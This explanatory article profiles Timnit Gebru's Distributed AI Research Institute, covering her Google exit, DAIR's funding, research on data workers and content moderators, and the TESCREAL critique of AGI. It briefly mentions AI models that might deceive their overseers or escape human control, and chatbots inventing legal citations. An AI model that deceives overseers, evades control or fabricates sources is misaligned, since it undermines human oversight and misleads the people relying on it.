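# Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR): leaders, research and positions

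## What is DAIR, and who leads it?

The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) is a small nonprofit that studies the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) and supports ways of building it that do not depend on large technology companies. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded it in December 2021, a year after she and Google parted in a public dispute. DAIR is best known for its research with the low-paid workers who prepare data for AI systems, and for Gebru's view that nobody should be trying to build artificial general intelligence.

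A large language model (LLM) learns from vast amounts of text to predict which words come next, which lets it produce text of its own. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical or intended system that can do most or all of the intellectual tasks people can do, though researchers disagree about which systems would qualify. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

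DAIR belongs to the field of AI ethics, which studies harms from systems already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. A researcher in this field might ask whether a hiring program turns down qualified women. DAIR's leaders reject much of what the AI safety community believes. That community is mostly separate from AI ethics and consists of the researchers, organisations and funders who work mainly on preventing catastrophe from advanced AI. They might ask, for example, whether a future model would deceive the people overseeing it.

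### Gebru at Google

Gebru grew up in Addis Ababa in an Eritrean family, fled Ethiopia at fifteen during its war with Eritrea, and eventually received asylum in the United States. She studied electrical engineering at Stanford and wrote signal-processing algorithms for Apple's first iPad. She returned to Stanford for a doctorate in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. One of her projects there estimated the income, race and voting patterns of American neighbourhoods from the cars visible in Google Street View.

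She became known for more critical work. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The Washington Post credits this line of research with pushing companies such as Amazon to change their practices. Gebru had also co-founded Black in AI, a group that supports Black researchers, after she counted no other Black women among some 8,500 people at the field's main conference in 2016.

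Google hired Gebru in 2018 to lead its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. She became what Fortune (2022) called "a prominent insider voice" questioning the industry's approach to AI.

In 2020, Gebru wrote a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and several colleagues, published the next year as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?* They began by arguing that training ever larger models takes a great deal of money and energy, and that the people who suffer most from climate change are rarely the ones the models serve. They asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives or flooded parts of Sudan to bear the environmental harm of English-language models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

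They also argued that a huge dataset need not be diverse. OpenAI had gathered the training text for GPT-2, an early LLM, by following links posted on Reddit, whose American users were then about two-thirds men and mostly young. Crude filters made things worse, because removing every page that contains certain sexual words also removes pages by and for gay and transgender people. Gebru was still making this argument in August 2026, when she said in the Democracy Now! interview *Deep Unlearning* that the internet "represents hegemonic views".

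The paper's title comes from a third claim. Bender, Gebru and their colleagues held that an LLM stitches together word sequences according to their statistics, "without any reference to meaning", like a parrot with a random, or "stochastic", element. They argued that people are so used to finding a mind behind fluent language that they find one here too, and trust the output more than they should. One of their examples was a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". They recommended spending more on choosing and documenting training data, and collecting no more than can be documented.

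Most of the paper brings together other people's findings rather than reporting new experiments. Its claims about energy and data are empirical and can be checked. Its claim about meaning is partly philosophical, and is the one people still dispute.

### The departure

Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the names of all Google employees off it. Jeff Dean, then head of Google AI, later told staff that the paper left out too much recent work on reducing the bias and energy use it described. Gebru replied by email that she would remove her name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and how, and if it set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise, she would work with the company on a date for leaving, after a suitable interval. She also wrote to a mailing list for women in Google Brain, the company's AI research division, accusing Google of "silencing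 marginalized voices" and dismissing its diversity programmes as a waste of time.

Google ended Gebru's employment immediately in early December 2020 and said it was accepting her resignation. Gebru has said ever since that Google fired her.

Gebru and Google agree on nearly all of the facts and mostly dispute whether she was fired or resigned. Although Gebru offered to discuss a leaving date if certain conditions were not met, that was a conditional resignation at most, and Google alone chose the date. "Fired" therefore seems the fairer description.

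Google's motive is harder to establish, and DAIR and Gebru describe it differently. In its staff biography, DAIR says Google fired her "for raising issues of discrimination in the workplace" and does not mention the paper. In her profile on the social network Mastodon, Gebru says she was fired both for writing about the dangers of LLMs and for raising awareness of workplace discrimination. The sequence of events supports Gebru's account. The dispute started with the paper, but in the message that ended her job, which Gebru made public, a Google manager complained about her email to the women's list. The dispute and the email came within days of each other, and probably neither alone would have ended her job.

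About 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 academics and other supporters signed a letter condemning the company. A few months later, Google also fired Mitchell, after accusing her of searching its servers for evidence of how it had treated Gebru. Mitchell is listed on the published paper under the pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell". After an internal review, Google said it would change how it handles research on sensitive topics and the departure of certain employees.

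### An institute outside the industry

Gebru concluded that a company will not keep funding research that threatens its products. She launched DAIR on 2 December 2021, the anniversary of her exit. "I've been frustrated for a long time about the incentive structures", she told The Washington Post, adding that none of them suited the work she wanted to do. In its launch statement, *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute On Anniversary of Ouster* (2021), DAIR promised a place where researchers around the world could set their own agenda, starting from the communities they live in. "AI needs to be brought back down to earth," Gebru said in it. In a June 2026 interview, Scientific American's *Timnit Gebru*, she said she wanted research funding kept separate from the military as well as from corporations.

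The MacArthur Foundation's grant record, *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*, describes DAIR's belief that AI is not inevitable, that people can prevent its harms, and that it can do good if a wider range of people decide how to make and use it. More of DAIR's work is criticism than invention. When its website grouped projects by theme, it listed nine under exposing harms and countering hype, and six under new technological futures.

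Foundations fund DAIR. It started with $3.7 million from the MacArthur, Ford, Open Society and Rockefeller foundations and the Kapor Center, according to The Washington Post. DAIR's launch statement didn't mention Rockefeller, but the Rockefeller Foundation records a 2021 grant towards the new centre. At first DAIR was legally a project of Code for Science and Society, a nonprofit that receives and administers money for younger projects. The Ford Foundation's *Core support to the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* shows that Ford's next contribution, $1.1 million in August 2023, still went through that nonprofit.

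DAIR formed its own nonprofit corporation in March 2024. In 2025 it received $800,000 from the MacArthur Foundation for general operations and two grants from the Ford Foundation. One Ford grant provided $1.25 million for general support and ran until September 2026. The other provides $1 million for a project on African languages and runs until July 2028. Ford has committed a total of $3.35 million to DAIR since 2023.

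The new corporation's first tax return with any activity covers the year from July 2024 and is available on Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofits' filings. DAIR reported revenue of $7.13 million, expenses of $1.70 million and year-end net assets of $5.43 million. The revenue figure makes DAIR look richer than it is, because nonprofits generally record a multi-year grant when the funder commits it, and the total probably includes money transferred from the old host. The expenses are a better guide to DAIR's size, though they may be a little low because the move between the two organisations seems to have taken part of the year. At that rate of spending, the net assets would last about three years.

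In the filing, DAIR reported paying Gebru $3,822. This most likely covers only the last days of 2024, when she had just moved to the new payroll, because tax returns of this kind list individual pay by calendar year. DAIR's expenses for the full tax year include $198,191 for its officers, and she is the only officer who draws a salary.

So DAIR is independent of Google and its rivals, and quite dependent on a few large foundations. Its programmes earned $2,396 that year.

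DAIR also depends on Gebru. Siviq's copy of the return lists a board of three: Gebru, the information scholar Safiya Noble as chair, and the Kenyan engineer Ciira wa Maina as secretary and treasurer. Under the bylaws, Gebru may appoint up to four directors at her own discretion, and the board cannot remove this right without her written consent. This arrangement is slightly awkward for an organisation that objects to concentrated power, but it prevents a board from forcing her out as Google's managers did.

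### Who does the work

"Distributed" refers to where DAIR's staff work. DAIR describes them as researchers, organisers and activists in North America, Europe and Africa. In the tax return, it counted 15 people outside the United States, including seven in sub-Saharan Africa and four in Europe, and reported spending about $471,000 abroad, more than a quarter of its total spending. DAIR formally has no employees, because a payroll company employs the American staff. The idea is that a researcher in Johannesburg or Nairobi should be able to do AI research without having to move to California and take up the questions that researchers there pursue.

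Gebru is executive director, a post she still held when Democracy Now! interviewed her in August 2026. Alex Hanna, a sociologist who also worked on Google's Ethical AI team, is director of research. Hanna studies the data behind AI systems and how it deepens inequalities of race, gender and class, and co-wrote *The AI Con* (2025), a book against AI hype, with Bender. Hanna and the engineer Dylan Baker left Google for DAIR in February 2022. The February 2023 date in some accounts must be wrong, because MIT Technology Review wrote about Hanna's move in October 2022.

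Milagros Miceli, an Argentine sociologist, is research lead. She also heads a research group at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin and runs the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which data workers investigate their own workplaces.

The rest of the team, as DAIR listed it in late 2025, has an unusual mix of backgrounds for an AI laboratory. Nyalleng Moorosi, a senior researcher, was among the first employees of Google's research lab in Africa. Kathleen Siminyu works on software for African languages, and Adio Dinika is a political scientist who studies platform labour in Africa. Other fellows have no conventional research background. Adrienne Williams began organising in 2018, while teaching at a charter school, and did more of it in 2020 after working as an Amazon delivery driver. Krystal Kauffman worked on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and leads Turkopticon,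 an organisation that defends its workers. Meron Estefanos is a radio journalist who has spent 17 years negotiating the release of kidnapped refugees.

DAIR deliberately hires people with first-hand experience of the systems it studies, and treats that experience as expertise equal to a doctorate. An organiser who studies her own industry may be biased by what she expects to find, but she may also know to ask questions that an outsider would never think of.

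### Mapping apartheid from above

DAIR's first research fellow, Raesetje Sefala, works on a project that gives a fair idea of the kind of AI research the institute wants. South Africa's apartheid governments assigned each racial group its own residential areas and pushed Black people into townships, often far from city centres. South Africa repealed the laws in the early 1990s, but the townships remain, some just across a road from gated estates. It is hard to track how they have changed since then using official figures, because the national census has put townships and wealthy suburbs in the same category, formal residential areas.

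Sefala, Gebru and colleagues set out to separate the two in *Constructing a Visual Dataset to Study the Effects of Spatial Apartheid in South Africa* (2021). They started with 6,768 high-resolution satellite images of all nine provinces, taken between 2006 and 2017, and overlaid them with land-use outlines and the coordinates of individual buildings. By combining these layers and correcting the result over several rounds, they labelled every pixel as wealthy residential, non-wealthy residential, non-residential or vacant. A computer vision model trained on those labels can classify images from other years, so researchers can see which neighbourhoods grew and what replaced the empty land.

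The team did this cheaply, whereas others had spent more than $1 million labelling datasets a seventh of the size. Press reports at DAIR's launch also described an early finding from one densely populated area that apartheid law had reserved for people who were not white. Most of the vacant land developers built on there between 2011 and 2017 had become housing for wealthy people.

That is one area, and it would take many more to establish a national pattern. The labels are also coarse. They divide places into two classes of wealth, based on land records and appearance rather than household income. Still, it was the first publicly available dataset of its kind, and it can help answer a question that people in the townships have reason to ask. The technique is close to the one Gebru had used at Stanford to infer the characteristics of American neighbourhoods from their cars. But this time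 the question came from Sefala, who is South African and started from the segregation that she and her neighbours could see.

DAIR takes the same approach to its language work. About 7 million people speak Tigrinya, a language of Ethiopia and Eritrea, as their mother tongue, according to the MacArthur Foundation, and AI tools serve them badly. Asmelash Teka Hadgu, a part-time fellow at DAIR, co-founded Lesan, a start-up that translates between Tigrinya, Amharic and English. Little text in Tigrinya and Amharic exists online, so Lesan's engineers scanned printed material with software they had written for the Ethiopic script, matched sentences across languages, and trained a translation model on the pairs. In their own tests in 2021, human judges rated its translations above Google's and Microsoft's. That lead may well have shrunk, because general-purpose models have improved greatly since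 then.

With its $1 million language grant, the Ford Foundation is betting that such companies can survive together. The foundation's *Core support for the Huniki Federation initiative* describes the federation as a cooperative of African language start-ups that will jointly sell services in many languages. It is not yet clear whether customers will prefer it to a single large model from a big company, but their choice will be a good test of DAIR's claim that there is another way to build AI.

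### Gebru's standing in 2026

On 30 September 2026 Gebru won a Right Livelihood Award, a prize created in 1980 for work towards a more just and peaceful world. Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026) honours her "for challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence", and for pioneering technology "rooted in justice, lived experience and human agency". She was one of four winners chosen from 200 nominations, alongside a Pakistani human rights lawyer, an association of Georgian lawyers and a movement of women farmers in southern Africa, according to ABC News' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026). The foundation scheduled the ceremony for 1 December in Stockholm.

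Gebru's book, *Deep Unlearning*, is due out in the US on 16 February 2027, according to Simon & Schuster, and in Britain on 2 March, according to Foyles. Simon & Schuster advertises it as "part memoir and part manifesto", and as a book about ideology as much as technology. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres call this ideology TESCREAL and hold it responsible for the race to build AGI.

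## What has DAIR found about the workers behind AI?

Much of DAIR's evidence about today's AI industry comes from data workers, the people who label, collect, check or moderate data for AI systems and online platforms. Before a program can recognise cats, people must label many pictures of them. LLMs require similar work, which can be much less pleasant. AFP's Rojas (2025) reported in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* that for a model to learn to write autopsy reports, workers must sort and annotate thousands of crime scene images.

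Other data workers record speech or write text to order, or check a system's answers. The Data Workers' Inquiry's *Our Methodology* also counts content moderators, who decide whether posts break a platform's rules, because their decisions also train the software that detects hate speech. Some workers pose as an AI system, to stand in when the software fails or to show it what a good answer looks like.

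Few of these people work for the company whose product they improve. Technology companies find them through outsourcing firms, such as Sama in Nairobi, or through websites that hand out small tasks. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) counts 17 major firms moderating content across 43 of Africa's 55 countries, mostly for North American and European clients. Miceli, DAIR's research lead, told Dachwitz in *The hidden workers behind AI tell their stories* that nobody feels responsible for the workers when problems arise under this arrangement. Most workers sign non-disclosure agreements. Some have gone without a lawyer or a therapist because their employer told them talking to one would break the agreement.

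Nobody knows how many data workers there are. Miceli has quoted a World Bank range of 154 million to 435 million, but the bank was counting all online gig workers, including freelance designers and programmers.

In an early DAIR essay, *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Adrienne Williams, Miceli and Gebru argued that AI ethics had concentrated on biased data and unfair models when it should have centred on exploited workers. They wanted the field to support workers who organise across borders. Krystal Kauffman was already doing something like this at Turkopticon, which began as a browser add-on that let workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk rate the clients posting tasks. Clients can reject finished work without paying for it, and warnings from other workers help people avoid clients who do this.

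### The Data Workers' Inquiry

After interviewing around 100 data workers, Miceli began to doubt the value of the interviews. She recalls in *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry* that she had built a career on the workers' stories while their working conditions stayed the same. In mid-2023 she started planning a project in which workers would do the research themselves. DAIR, the Weizenbaum Institute and the Technical University of Berlin launched the project in July 2024. They took the idea from Karl Marx, who in 1880 put 100 questions to French workers because he believed only they could describe their conditions with full knowledge.

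*Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research* (Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, 2025) explains how the project works. The researchers recruit data workers who already take part in a union, works council or similar group, and so have some practice in handling risk. Each worker spends 50 to 70 hours on an inquiry over two to three months (up to four, according to the project website) and earns €35 an hour. This is the rate a German university pays a beginning researcher, and more than twenty times what Sama used to pay its moderators.

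The workers choose their own questions. After some training in research methods, they interview or survey their colleagues. They have an adviser from the organising team and a budget for paying participants. They also choose the format, so the collection includes comics, podcasts and animated films as well as reports. Between 2023 and 2025, 25 workers from ten countries, including Kenya, Syria, Venezuela and Germany, produced 21 works.

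Many of the workers break a non-disclosure agreement by taking part. Each worker decides whether to use a real name and whether to name the employer, and a local lawyer reads every piece before publication. Three Meta moderators in Germany, who worked for the outsourcing firm Telus Digital, named both companies in their podcast. They used pseudonyms, distorted their voices and spoke German, because their accents in English might have identified them. The organisers let anyone reuse the finished works, so that journalists can quote the workers without asking them to relive their worst experiences in another interview.

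### Meta's moderators in Nairobi

Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan moderated Facebook posts for Sama from March 2021 until the firm laid off 260 moderators in early 2023. *Content moderation* (Gebrekidan, 2024) draws on her experience and on interviews and questionnaires with more than 15 former colleagues.

Several of the moderators had expected to work in a call centre. They trained for three weeks on fairly mild material, which left them unprepared for the killings, suicides and child abuse they then had to review. They worked eight hours a day, with 50 seconds for each post, while supervisors patrolled behind them. Sama paid them about $1.50 an hour, or 40,000 Kenyan shillings a month after tax, plus a bonus of $100 a quarter if they kept their accuracy at 90%. They could take a 20-minute "wellness break" twice a week if a supervisor agreed. After TIME magazine exposed these conditions in 2022,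 Sama raised the monthly pay to 60,000 shillings. The moderators say it also cut the breaks to one a week in retaliation.

Gebrekidan's account of the war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, matters to Facebook's users as well as its moderators. Calls to kill Tigrayans spread on the platform after fighting began in November 2020, but Sama hired its first eight Tigrinya speakers only in March 2021, four months into the war (not a year, as Gebrekidan says). These moderators reviewed footage of massacres without knowing whether their own families were alive. Sama put them on a team with Amharic speakers, although the two communities were at war, and the team had to agree on what counted as hate speech. Hellerstein's independent report, *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (2023), is consistent with this account and describes a Sama moderator who saw his friends'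 faces a few weeks into the job.

Botlhokwa Ranta, a South African, did the same work and wanted to know how it affected migrant women. *The Unknown Women of Content Moderation* (Ranta, 2024) tells the stories of eight women, starting with Ranta's own. Her sister died two months after Ranta moved to Nairobi, and her supervisors refused to switch her to less disturbing material. When a doctor advised two weeks' rest during a difficult pregnancy, Sama had her working from home after three days. The firm deducted national health insurance from her pay for over a year. She learned only when her baby was in critical care that the firm had stopped passing the money on three months after she arrived.

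Some of the women suffered sexual violence. In Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Dual roles in the Data Workers' Inquiry project*, one of the organisers recalls a woman who went to work each day with her rapist. Leaving was hard for migrants, who had often borrowed money to come and whose visas depended on the job. When the layoffs came, Sama refused to fly foreign workers home unless they accepted its severance offer, according to Ranta. During her interviews, she found a group of former colleagues stranded in Nairobi. She and the organisers raised the money for passports and tickets for 11 women.

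Kauna Ibrahim Malgwi, a clinical psychologist, moderated Hausa-language posts at Sama and developed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). In *A Mental Health Intervention for Data Workers*, Malgwi (2025) proposes a programme of care designed for content moderators and asks Meta and other platforms to pay for it. It includes group sessions led by moderators. She is still looking for partners, so nobody knows yet how well it would work.

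### Posing as a machine

Better pay does not remove every problem. Two graduates of prestigious French universities earn $25 an hour from Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. Outlier sends them real conversations between an LLM and users of a social network. The names are removed, but the users don't know that anyone is reading. The graduates write the reply the LLM should have given next, and the social network uses it to train the model.

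In the comic *Behind the Face of AI*, Clara and B (2026) complain of impossible deadlines and constantly changing rules that flatten the personal style Outlier hired them for. They say that if they write too well, they risk being accused of using AI. They concede that the ending is dramatic but say the main character's distress is close to what people in the job feel.

Michael Geoffrey Asia, in Nairobi, earned five cents a message for romantic and sexual chats in which he played three to five invented people at once. He told his wife that he was fixing servers. Users sometimes asked whether he was real. For *The Quiet Cost of Emotional Labor* (Asia, 2025), he also interviewed seven colleagues, one of whom said the work had ended his relationship. Asia suspected that the company was using his messages to train AI companions, or was passing him off as one, but he never found out. The project's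 website calls him an "AI impersonator", though his evidence doesn't establish that he was one.

### How common are these abuses?

The organisers picked people who were already organising, and who were therefore more likely than their colleagues to have a grievance. Those people then interviewed workers who trusted them. This method works well for finding out what can happen at a company like Sama, but poorly for finding out how often it happens. Gebrekidan writes that most moderators became addicted to drugs or other harmful habits after about a year, which some 15 interviews cannot establish.

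DAIR, which treats first-hand experience as expertise, replies that workers have "epistemic authority" over their own work. Miceli and colleagues add that choosing a method is never politically neutral, and that they want research to help workers organise. The point about authority is persuasive but limited. A moderator knows better than a visiting academic what it is like to watch eight hours of violence, or why nobody dares to talk to the company's counsellor. But she has no special knowledge of moderators in another firm or country.

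Not all workers share DAIR's views. One community researcher supported free-market policies and criticised socialism. The organisers report this and ask whether they had wrongly assumed that workers would share the project's politics.

For *Beyond Content Exposure* (2026), Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues gave a standard ten-question test of psychological distress to 134 current and former content moderators from 12 African countries, nearly all of whom had worked on Meta's platforms or TikTok. Their average score was 21.9, and a score above 20 indicates moderate-to-severe distress. An earlier survey of 160 moderators, mostly in Europe and Asia, had found an average of 10.7. Among the African moderators, 78% of those who had worked on Meta's platforms were in the two most serious categories of distress, compared with 47% of those who had worked on TikTok.

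DAIR researchers are among the authors, as are Gebrekidan and Malgwi, and a grant to DAIR paid for part of the work, so this is not an independent check. The team recruited through moderators' private groups, with help from union members, and acknowledges that this may have biased the sample. The 49 Meta moderators in the sample were all former moderators, because approaching current ones might have put them at risk. Former moderators without work were considerably more distressed than those who had found some, so unemployment probably explains part of Meta's bad result. After adjusting for employment, drug use and several other factors, the researchers found no clear difference between Meta and TikTok.

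The TikTok moderators who were still employed may be the fairest group to compare with the earlier survey. They averaged 17.2, still far above 10.7.

The survey also tempers some of the stronger claims. Of the former Meta moderators, 46% said they used drugs or medication to cope. That is an alarming share, but it is less than half and may include people taking prescribed medication. Miceli, one of the survey's authors, told The Guardian in a passage reposted by Stephens (2026) that she had "yet to see evidence" of moderators escaping psychological harm, but nine people in the survey scored in the healthy range.

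Others have reached similar conclusions. *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), by the British labour rights group Equidem, draws on interviews with 113 data workers in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines, and reports psychological, sexual and economic harm in this work. In December 2024 The Guardian reported that a psychiatrist had diagnosed severe PTSD in more than 140 former Facebook moderators in Kenya. The diagnoses were made for a lawsuit against Meta and Sama, so these moderators were not a random sample either, but a clinical diagnosis is stronger evidence than a questionnaire.

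Serious psychological harm seems to have been widespread among Meta's moderators in Nairobi, and moderators elsewhere seem to suffer it too. There is no comparable figure for data workers in general. Workers who spend the day drawing boxes around cars in images have different problems, and low pay is probably the main one.

### What the companies say

Meta told The Guardian that its contracts require outsourcing firms to provide counselling, round-the-clock support and private healthcare, and that moderators can blur images or view them in black and white. Telus told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) that it has "a comprehensive well-being framework" and allows unlimited wellness breaks. The Guardian questioned eight Indian firms. Only two said they offered psychological support, and the others argued that the work was not demanding enough to need it.

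The workers mostly dispute how well these measures work, rather than whether they exist. One of Gebrekidan's colleagues pointed out that she had to unblur an image to judge it. All 15 moderators whom Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed found their employers' wellness programmes unhelpful, and they feared that counsellors told managers what they heard. One moderator calculated that the two therapists on her shift could see at most 42 people a day, while more than 200 were working. If the companies have evidence that their programmes help, they could answer these criticisms by publishing it.

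### What has changed by 2026

Workers in Kenya are better organised than they were, though only some of this is due to DAIR. Moderators formed the African Content Moderators Union in 2023, a year before the inquiry's launch. *Data Workers Organizing*, a film by Mathenge (2024) for the project, records how the union was formed. The inquiry was more involved with the Data Labelers Association. Asia is one of the association's founders, and Miceli's team helped to organise its online launch in February 2025. The association has since mobilised workers across Kenya and drawn up standards for decent conditions, according to *Data work under big tech is a form of modern slavery* (Kalia, 2026).

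The project's influence in Germany is harder to judge. Miceli writes that her team stood by the Telus moderators when they founded a works council, but the 2025 paper says they already had one when they joined the project. She also helped bring data workers to the European Parliament in November 2024, an event that Télécom Paris' *(Un)Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls the first of its kind at a European institution. Miceli and her colleagues say their findings have informed policymakers, but they do not cite a law that changed as a result. Miceli herself says the project "didn't fix data work or change the AI industry".

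The main lawsuits also began before the inquiry. Daniel Motaung, whom Sama had fired after he tried to organise a strike, sued Meta and Sama in 2022. The moderators who lost their jobs in 2023 also sued, claiming that the companies had dismissed them for trying to unionise. Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that Meta could face trial there. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that another 30 former moderators are demanding 3.6 billion shillings, about $28 million. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that Meta was still under pressure over its moderators' mental health in November 2026.

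A separate Kenyan ruling may matter more in daily life. Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that it gives outsourced workers the right to join unions and benefit from collective agreements.

But a union can bargain only while there are jobs to bargain over. After the 2023 layoffs, Meta moved this moderation work to Ghana, where conditions are worse, according to Abdelkadir and colleagues. In April 2026 Sama announced that it would cut 1,108 more jobs in Nairobi because Meta had ended another contract, which Sama said it had tried to keep (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). Mark Graham, who directs the labour research group Fairwork, told the Bureau that these jobs are so easy to move that countries end up in "a race to the bottom". Kenya's government wants to keep the jobs. Gathimba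 (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the government has effectively taken Meta's side in a case that accuses the company of amplifying hatred during the Tigray war.

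## Why does DAIR oppose building AGI?

DAIR would still object to the AI industry if data workers were better paid, because Gebru thinks the leading companies are wrong to try to build AGI. She and Torres, who studies human extinction, made this case in *The TESCREAL Bundle: Eugenics and the Promise of Utopia through Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper that the journal First Monday published in April 2024. DAIR has adopted the paper and built a web page around it, titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, that explains how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. Hanna and Bender also recommend the paper in *The Myth of AGI*.

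Gebru and Torres make two independent arguments against building AGI. The first is that nobody can properly test a system that has no defined use. The second is that the wish to build AGI grew out of eugenics, the movement to breed "better" people, and still carries its prejudices.

### Testing a machine that is meant to do everything

Engineers need to know what people will use a system for before they can test whether it is safe. Gebru and Torres call a system with no defined set of tasks "unscoped", and AGI would be the extreme case. Its builders do not agree on what it is. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an illustrated guide to the paper, collects several definitions. OpenAI's charter describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while the editors of the first book on AGI wanted a program with its own thoughts, worries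 and feelings. A safety test designed for one of these would be little use for the other.

Gebru and Torres would rather people built narrow tools, such as a program that recognises a crop disease from photographs of leaves. Its makers can photograph plants on the farms where people will use it, ask plant pathologists which ones are diseased, and count how many infections the program misses and how many healthy plants it labels as diseased. They can then warn farmers if it fails in poor light, or decide not to release it if it misses too many infections.

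Their contrasting example is Galactica, an LLM that Meta released in 2022 and advertised as able to summarise academic papers, solve maths problems "and more". Users soon got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects from crushed glass to antisemitism, and Meta withdrew the public demo after three days. Meta could have tested what Galactica wrote about crushed glass, but only if someone had thought of that subject beforehand. The makers of the leaf program might overlook something too, but the difference in degree is large because they can at least list the conditions the program has to handle.

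The usual reply is that companies can test a general system for particular dangers. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) describes the safety frameworks that leading developers publish. Most cover the same three dangers: a model that helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, one that helps someone attack computer systems, and one that escapes human control. If a model reaches a set level of ability in one of these areas, the framework requires the company to act. Customers can also limit a general model to particular uses. A hospital might allow one only to draft discharge letters, and test it thoroughly on that task.

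Most frameworks set no threshold for discrimination, according to Silva and Oduro, so they don't require a company to act if its model disadvantages Black people who apply for jobs or housing. But Nvidia's framework does cover "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends serious cases to an ethics committee. Other companies could do the same, so this gap does not prove that general systems are untestable.

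Harms that nobody has listed are harder to test for. Gebru and Torres point to lawyers fined for citing cases a chatbot had made up, and to people who weren't told that their mental-health advice came from a chatbot. A tester can add each of these harms to the list once it has happened.

A general-purpose computer has no defined set of tasks either, and societies accept computers and regulate what people do with them. This comparison is only a partial defense of general systems, because people can specify and test computer programs one at a time, whereas a chatbot will answer a question about chest pain as readily as one about pasta. The hospital example also partly supports Gebru and Torres, since limiting the model's scope makes it safer. Their argument is therefore strong for restricting general models in risky uses but weaker for never building them, because that depends on how much good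 the models do as well as on what testers miss.

### Seven ideologies

Why would anyone want such a machine? Gebru and Torres answer with the acronym TESCREAL. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation between them, Torres says they coined it because their draft had become unmanageable. Every time they mentioned an influential person, they had to list all the movements that person belonged to. The letters stand for seven groups of believers:

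- Transhumanists want people to enhance their bodies and minds with technology, perhaps until they become "posthuman".
- Extropians, who founded the first organised transhumanist group in 1988, add a faith in free markets and limitless growth.
- Singularitarians expect AI to begin improving itself and quickly leave human intelligence far behind.
- Cosmists, in the modern sense, want our descendants to spread through space and re-engineer the universe.
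- Rationalists, a community that formed around the blog LessWrong, train themselves to reason better, and many of them have concluded that AI is among the most important things to reason about.
- Effective Altruists use evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible with limited money and time.
- Longtermists give great moral weight to the effects of today's actions on the far future.

People disagree about how much weight future lives deserve, and some longtermists multiply tiny reductions in extinction risk by enormous future populations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that the reachable universe could support 10^58 digital people. By that estimate, a project that reduced the risk of extinction by one chance in a trillion trillion (10^24) would save 10^34 future lives on average. Torres contrasts such numbers with the 1.3 billion people who live in multidimensional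 poverty today. If every possible future life counts as much as a present one, AGI matters far more than poverty, because a good AGI could bring those future people into existence and a bad one could prevent it.

Torres worked in the longtermist movement for years and left for three reasons. Its philosophical arguments turned out weaker than Torres had hoped, scholars who were not white men offered other ways of thinking about the future, and some past utopian movements had become violent. Gebru never believed in longtermism. She first heard the argument about tiny chances of extinction more than a decade before the Truthdig event and thought it ridiculous, but she could ignore it because it was then a fringe view. She became involved when people who held that view began funding the companies that dominate her field.

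### From eugenics to AGI

Gebru and Torres claim four links between these ideologies, which Jaiswal (2025) sets out in a summary also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The first is their ancestry in eugenics. Francis Galton coined the term in 1883 for improving the human stock by influencing who had children. California forcibly sterilised people it judged unfit from 1909 to 1979. The biologist Julian Huxley gave transhumanism its name in a 1957 essay, two years before he became president of the British Eugenics Society. Genetic engineering later raised the prospect of improving people within a single generation, and modern transhumanists embraced this as a personal choice. Torres thinks such a "liberal eugenics" would restrict people's freedom in practice.

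The movements also share members. Bostrom took part in the Extropian movement, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and helped found longtermism. His Oxford institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Ben Goertzel, the leading modern cosmist, co-edited that first book on AGI in 2007 and hoped for a "transhuman AGI". Shane Legg, who suggested the term "artificial general intelligence", later co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory. Gebru told the Truthdig audience that she had expected a subtle connection with eugenics and was surprised to find a direct one.

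The next link is a habit of expecting either paradise or extinction. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that the "default outcome" of an AGI with the wrong goals would be "doom", but still wanted people to build one with the right goals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has promised "unlimited intelligence and energy before the decade is out". Gebru and Torres see both predictions as part of the same outlook, in which paradise is the reward for building AGI and the danger of extinction is a reason to let only the right people build it.

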